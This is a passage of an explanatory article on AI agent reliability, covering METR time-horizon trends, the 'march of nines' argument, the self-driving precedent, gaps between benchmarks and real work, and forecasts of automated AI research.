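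By a rough calculation, success in these figures falls more slowly with task length than simple compounding predicts. If a task in the longer band were like two tasks from the shorter band in a row, the October success rate would fall from 46% to 21%, but OpenAI's estimate was 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, compared with an estimate of 13%. This doesn't show that agents recover from their mistakes, because researchers may hand over only the more promising long tasks.

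Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. This gap looks more like uneven ability than general unreliability, although the two kinds of work may also differ in length. The researchers' complaints also suggest limited ability. Some criticized the agents' research judgment, which more consistent execution would not fix, and others complained of "AI slop".

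The data can't show how many of the failures a second attempt would have fixed. An intervention might correct a careless error or, as Douglas's revised view in 2025 would suggest, supply information the agent never had, and OpenAI's count doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why are the effects on the wider economy still small?

AI companies' revenue has grown fast, which shows that customers expect the products to be worth paying for. But revenue is a poor measure of how much more those customers produce, and signs of higher productivity across the economy are still weak. According to Rabanser and colleagues, many people in the industry are puzzled that agents do so well on benchmarks but have had only gradual economic effects.

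Unreliability is plausibly part of what keeps agents from being more useful. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI, and that category included the burden of checking AI's work. An MIT study of text-based work, reported by Fortune (2026), estimated that by 2029 most models will complete 80% to 95% of such tasks to a "minimally sufficient" standard, which is around one nine of reliability (90%). The researchers thought widespread automation might still be some way off in fields that tolerate few errors.

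Several other explanations would hold even if agents never made a careless mistake. Benchmarks may overstate what agents can do, because models have sometimes seen the questions in training. Organizations take time to change how they work, and Rabanser and colleagues themselves say that human and organizational obstacles can be serious. Agents may also speed up only part of a job. If they did half of it instantly, the person's output could at most double, because the other half would take as long as before. In its own research, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace.

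The pattern of adoption does not show which explanation matters most. If the effort of checking their work limits agents most, they should spread fastest where checking is easy. Coding assistants fit this well, since programmers adopted them widely despite their errors. But work that is easy to check is also the easiest to train models on, so agents would do best in the same fields if ability were the main limit.

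## What does the claim imply about when AI will do long tasks?

Researchers who agree that reliability holds agents back still disagree about whether good agents are a year away or a decade. Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team behind Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that he expected useful agents to take a decade. He described progress as a "march of nines" in which each nine takes about the same amount of work. By his recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there and still had more to go.

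Karpathy set a high standard for agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Willison uses a less demanding definition, and had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before.

The case for fast progress uses the same arithmetic, since halving the per-step failure rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Karpathy's rule also implies exponential growth, because if each nine of reliability takes two years, the tasks an agent can finish get ten times longer every two years. So the disagreement is over how long each nine takes and how many a useful agent needs.

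### The self-driving precedent

Karpathy told Patel that he had taken a flawless ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The six years between a perfect demo and a small product fit the march of nines well.

His view of the present looks too gloomy. He said that deployments were still minimal and that even Waymo had very few cars. Waymo had only about 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, but it gave more than 14 million rides that year, over three times as many as in 2024. By its own count, its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes up to September 2025 than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is about one nine better. Progress looked slow until the cars were good enough, and then the service grew quickly.

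Agents may not need to wait as long as self-driving cars did. A crash can kill, so Waymo needed many nines of reliability before it could sell rides widely, while a coding agent can be useful even if it fails half the time. Karpathy accepted this for "vibe coding", casual programming where little depends on the result, but he thought mistakes in serious software could be nearly as harmful as mistakes on the road. Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff, which Karpathy counted against them because people are still involved. But a product that requests help at the right moments can get by with fewer nines, though current agents are poor at telling when they have failed.

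### How many months is a nine?

METR's time horizons give a rough estimate of how quickly agents will become more reliable. With a constant hazard rate, an agent's chance of failing a short task is roughly proportional to the task's length divided by the agent's 50% horizon. The agent therefore needs a horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings, to fail a tenth as often on the same task. That would take 23 months at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in early 2025, or 12 months at the 3.6-month doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

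Adding a nine of reliability takes more doublings if the hazard rate falls during a task, as in Hamilton's Weibull fits. The number of doublings is then 3.3 divided by k, the Weibull shape parameter. For k = 0.6, that is 5.5 doublings, or about 20 months at the current rate.

This table shows the wait until an agent can complete an eight-hour task at each success rate, if the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

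| Success rate on an eight-hour task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 16 months | 30 months |
| 99.9% | 28 months | 50 months |

The 50-month figure requires a 50% horizon of more than 200 years of full-time work, so it isn't credible as a literal forecast. Still, the choice of curve alone can nearly double the predicted wait for 99% reliability.

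The conversion also assumes that horizons at higher reliability grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects them to, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If they do, unreliability delays automation but doesn't cap it. With a constant hazard, for example, the 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so agents would reach 99% reliability on a task about 22 months after they reached 50%, whether the task takes a day or a month. If the 99% horizon doubled more slowly, the delay would grow with task length, and some jobs might not be automated for a very long time.

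The evidence for parallel trends is thin. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, listing its limitations for METR (2026), pointed out that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the sceptical case that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has measured horizons at 95% or 99%.

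Errors in the level of the horizons matter less for dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the true horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But it finds that this error moves forecasts by no more than about a year. That fits the conversion above, in which a tenfold increase in the horizon takes 12 months at the current doubling time.

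### What METR found in November 2026

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR changed its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, but these differences are not good evidence of a slowdown or a speed-up.

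Even forecasters close to the data have struggled to predict how fast horizons will grow. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon on its software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to her first guess, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

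The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they are improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There were few judgment tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates.

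These results limit the kinds of tasks that the conversion into months can cover. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. A trend measured on checkable software tasks gives little basis for predicting when agents will gain another nine of reliability at that kind of work.

### Was Douglas right?

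Douglas guessed in 2024 that agents might arrive suddenly once models gained an extra nine of reliability. We can check this guess against the 50% horizons METR has measured since then. The last two columns show the implied chance of completing an eight-hour task at each horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 minutes | 0.4% | 9% |
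| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 9% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 32% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 63% | 58% |
| Best public model, November 2026 | 27 hours | 81% | 72% |

On the constant-hazard curve, agents went within a year from nearly always failing a day's work to usually completing it. That is close to what Douglas described, although the horizon grew fairly steadily throughout. With k = 0.6, the success rate rises much more gradually, so the sudden jump is partly due to the choice of curve. Douglas was also only partly right about the cause. He expected the gain to come from the next increase in scale, but he said in 2025 that reinforcement learning had made much of the difference.

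His May 2025 forecast, that agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work within about a year, came true on METR's tasks but not in ordinary use. The task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time passed eight hours three months early. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but Cotra reports that it solved only four reliably. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. An employer would expect a junior engineer to do better. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

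### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work undermines the forecasts. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons and compared them with internal data on how agents perform at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced models of 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

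Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong measure. But METR's own 27-hour horizon leads to a similar result, since the curves fitted to its data imply an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 9 hours, or 20 to 44 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another possibility is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, is far ahead. A 33-fold lead would be five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. That is hard to believe when Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models take the top two places on ECI.

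The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing or the request contradicted itself, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. With a constant hazard, that would make its 80% horizon nearly four times shorter. If 19.5% of tasks were impossible, the horizon would be about 36 times shorter, and at 20% even a perfect agent could do no better than 80%. There may be a similar effect in OpenAI's data. Its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard would put their 80% horizon at around 50 minutes. But a wide spread in difficulty or careless failures on short tasks could produce the same pattern.

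A fixed 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about 18 months. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon has lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The rise in the success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, from 13% in March to 35% in October, gives this claim some support. If the hazard is constant, the rise implies a doubling time of a little over seven months, twice METR's figure. But if the hazard falls during a task, with k = 0.6, it implies about four and a half months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so the two success rates may not be comparable.

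### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

One of Naam's main targets is the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. The scenario's task-length curve uses 80% success, which is less than one nine, but applies that rate to very long tasks. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes a year of full-time work 80% of the time must complete an eight-hour task 99.9% of the time. With k = 0.6, it must complete the eight-hour task about 99.2% of the time. The scenario therefore assumes two or three nines on a day's work.

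By that measure, progress has fallen behind. A commenter in tdo's thread read the curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour in February 2026.

The AI Futures Project's later milestones do not include a success rate. An Automated Coder, for example, is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's horizons to estimate when the first one would arrive. The estimate depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. METR notes in its list of limitations that this assumption alone can move the estimated date from 2028 to 2050.

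Forecast dates have moved a good deal this year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group was focusing on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this milestone to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

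The main reason for that last change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and agents' reliability had little to do with it. The assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though 80% horizons had fallen behind the scenario's curve.

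### Could research speed up before agents are reliable?

Both things can be true if research tolerates failure better than most work does. Unlike a travel agency, which has to answer for every bad booking, a laboratory can throw away failed experiments. If only one in twenty of an agent's ideas for speeding up training works, but a quick test shows which ones do, the laboratory can test them all and keep those that work.

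A small trial fits this argument. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task suits unreliable agents especially well, because anyone can time the script and discard a change that slows it down.

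Much of research is harder to check. Suppose five of an agent's 100 ideas are good, and a test passes 90% of the good ones but also 10% of the bad ones. About 14 ideas will pass, and two-thirds of them will be bad. If the test passed only 1% of the bad ideas, about a sixth of those that passed would be bad. So a laboratory can tolerate unreliable ideas if its tests are reliable, but making them reliable may take a lot of computing power. A final training run that takes months is also much too expensive to repeat twenty times.

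Mistakes can also become harder to fix as agents improve. METR warns in its list of limitations that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more work.

Outsiders can't easily check whether these costs are already slowing research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment as showing no observed bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.
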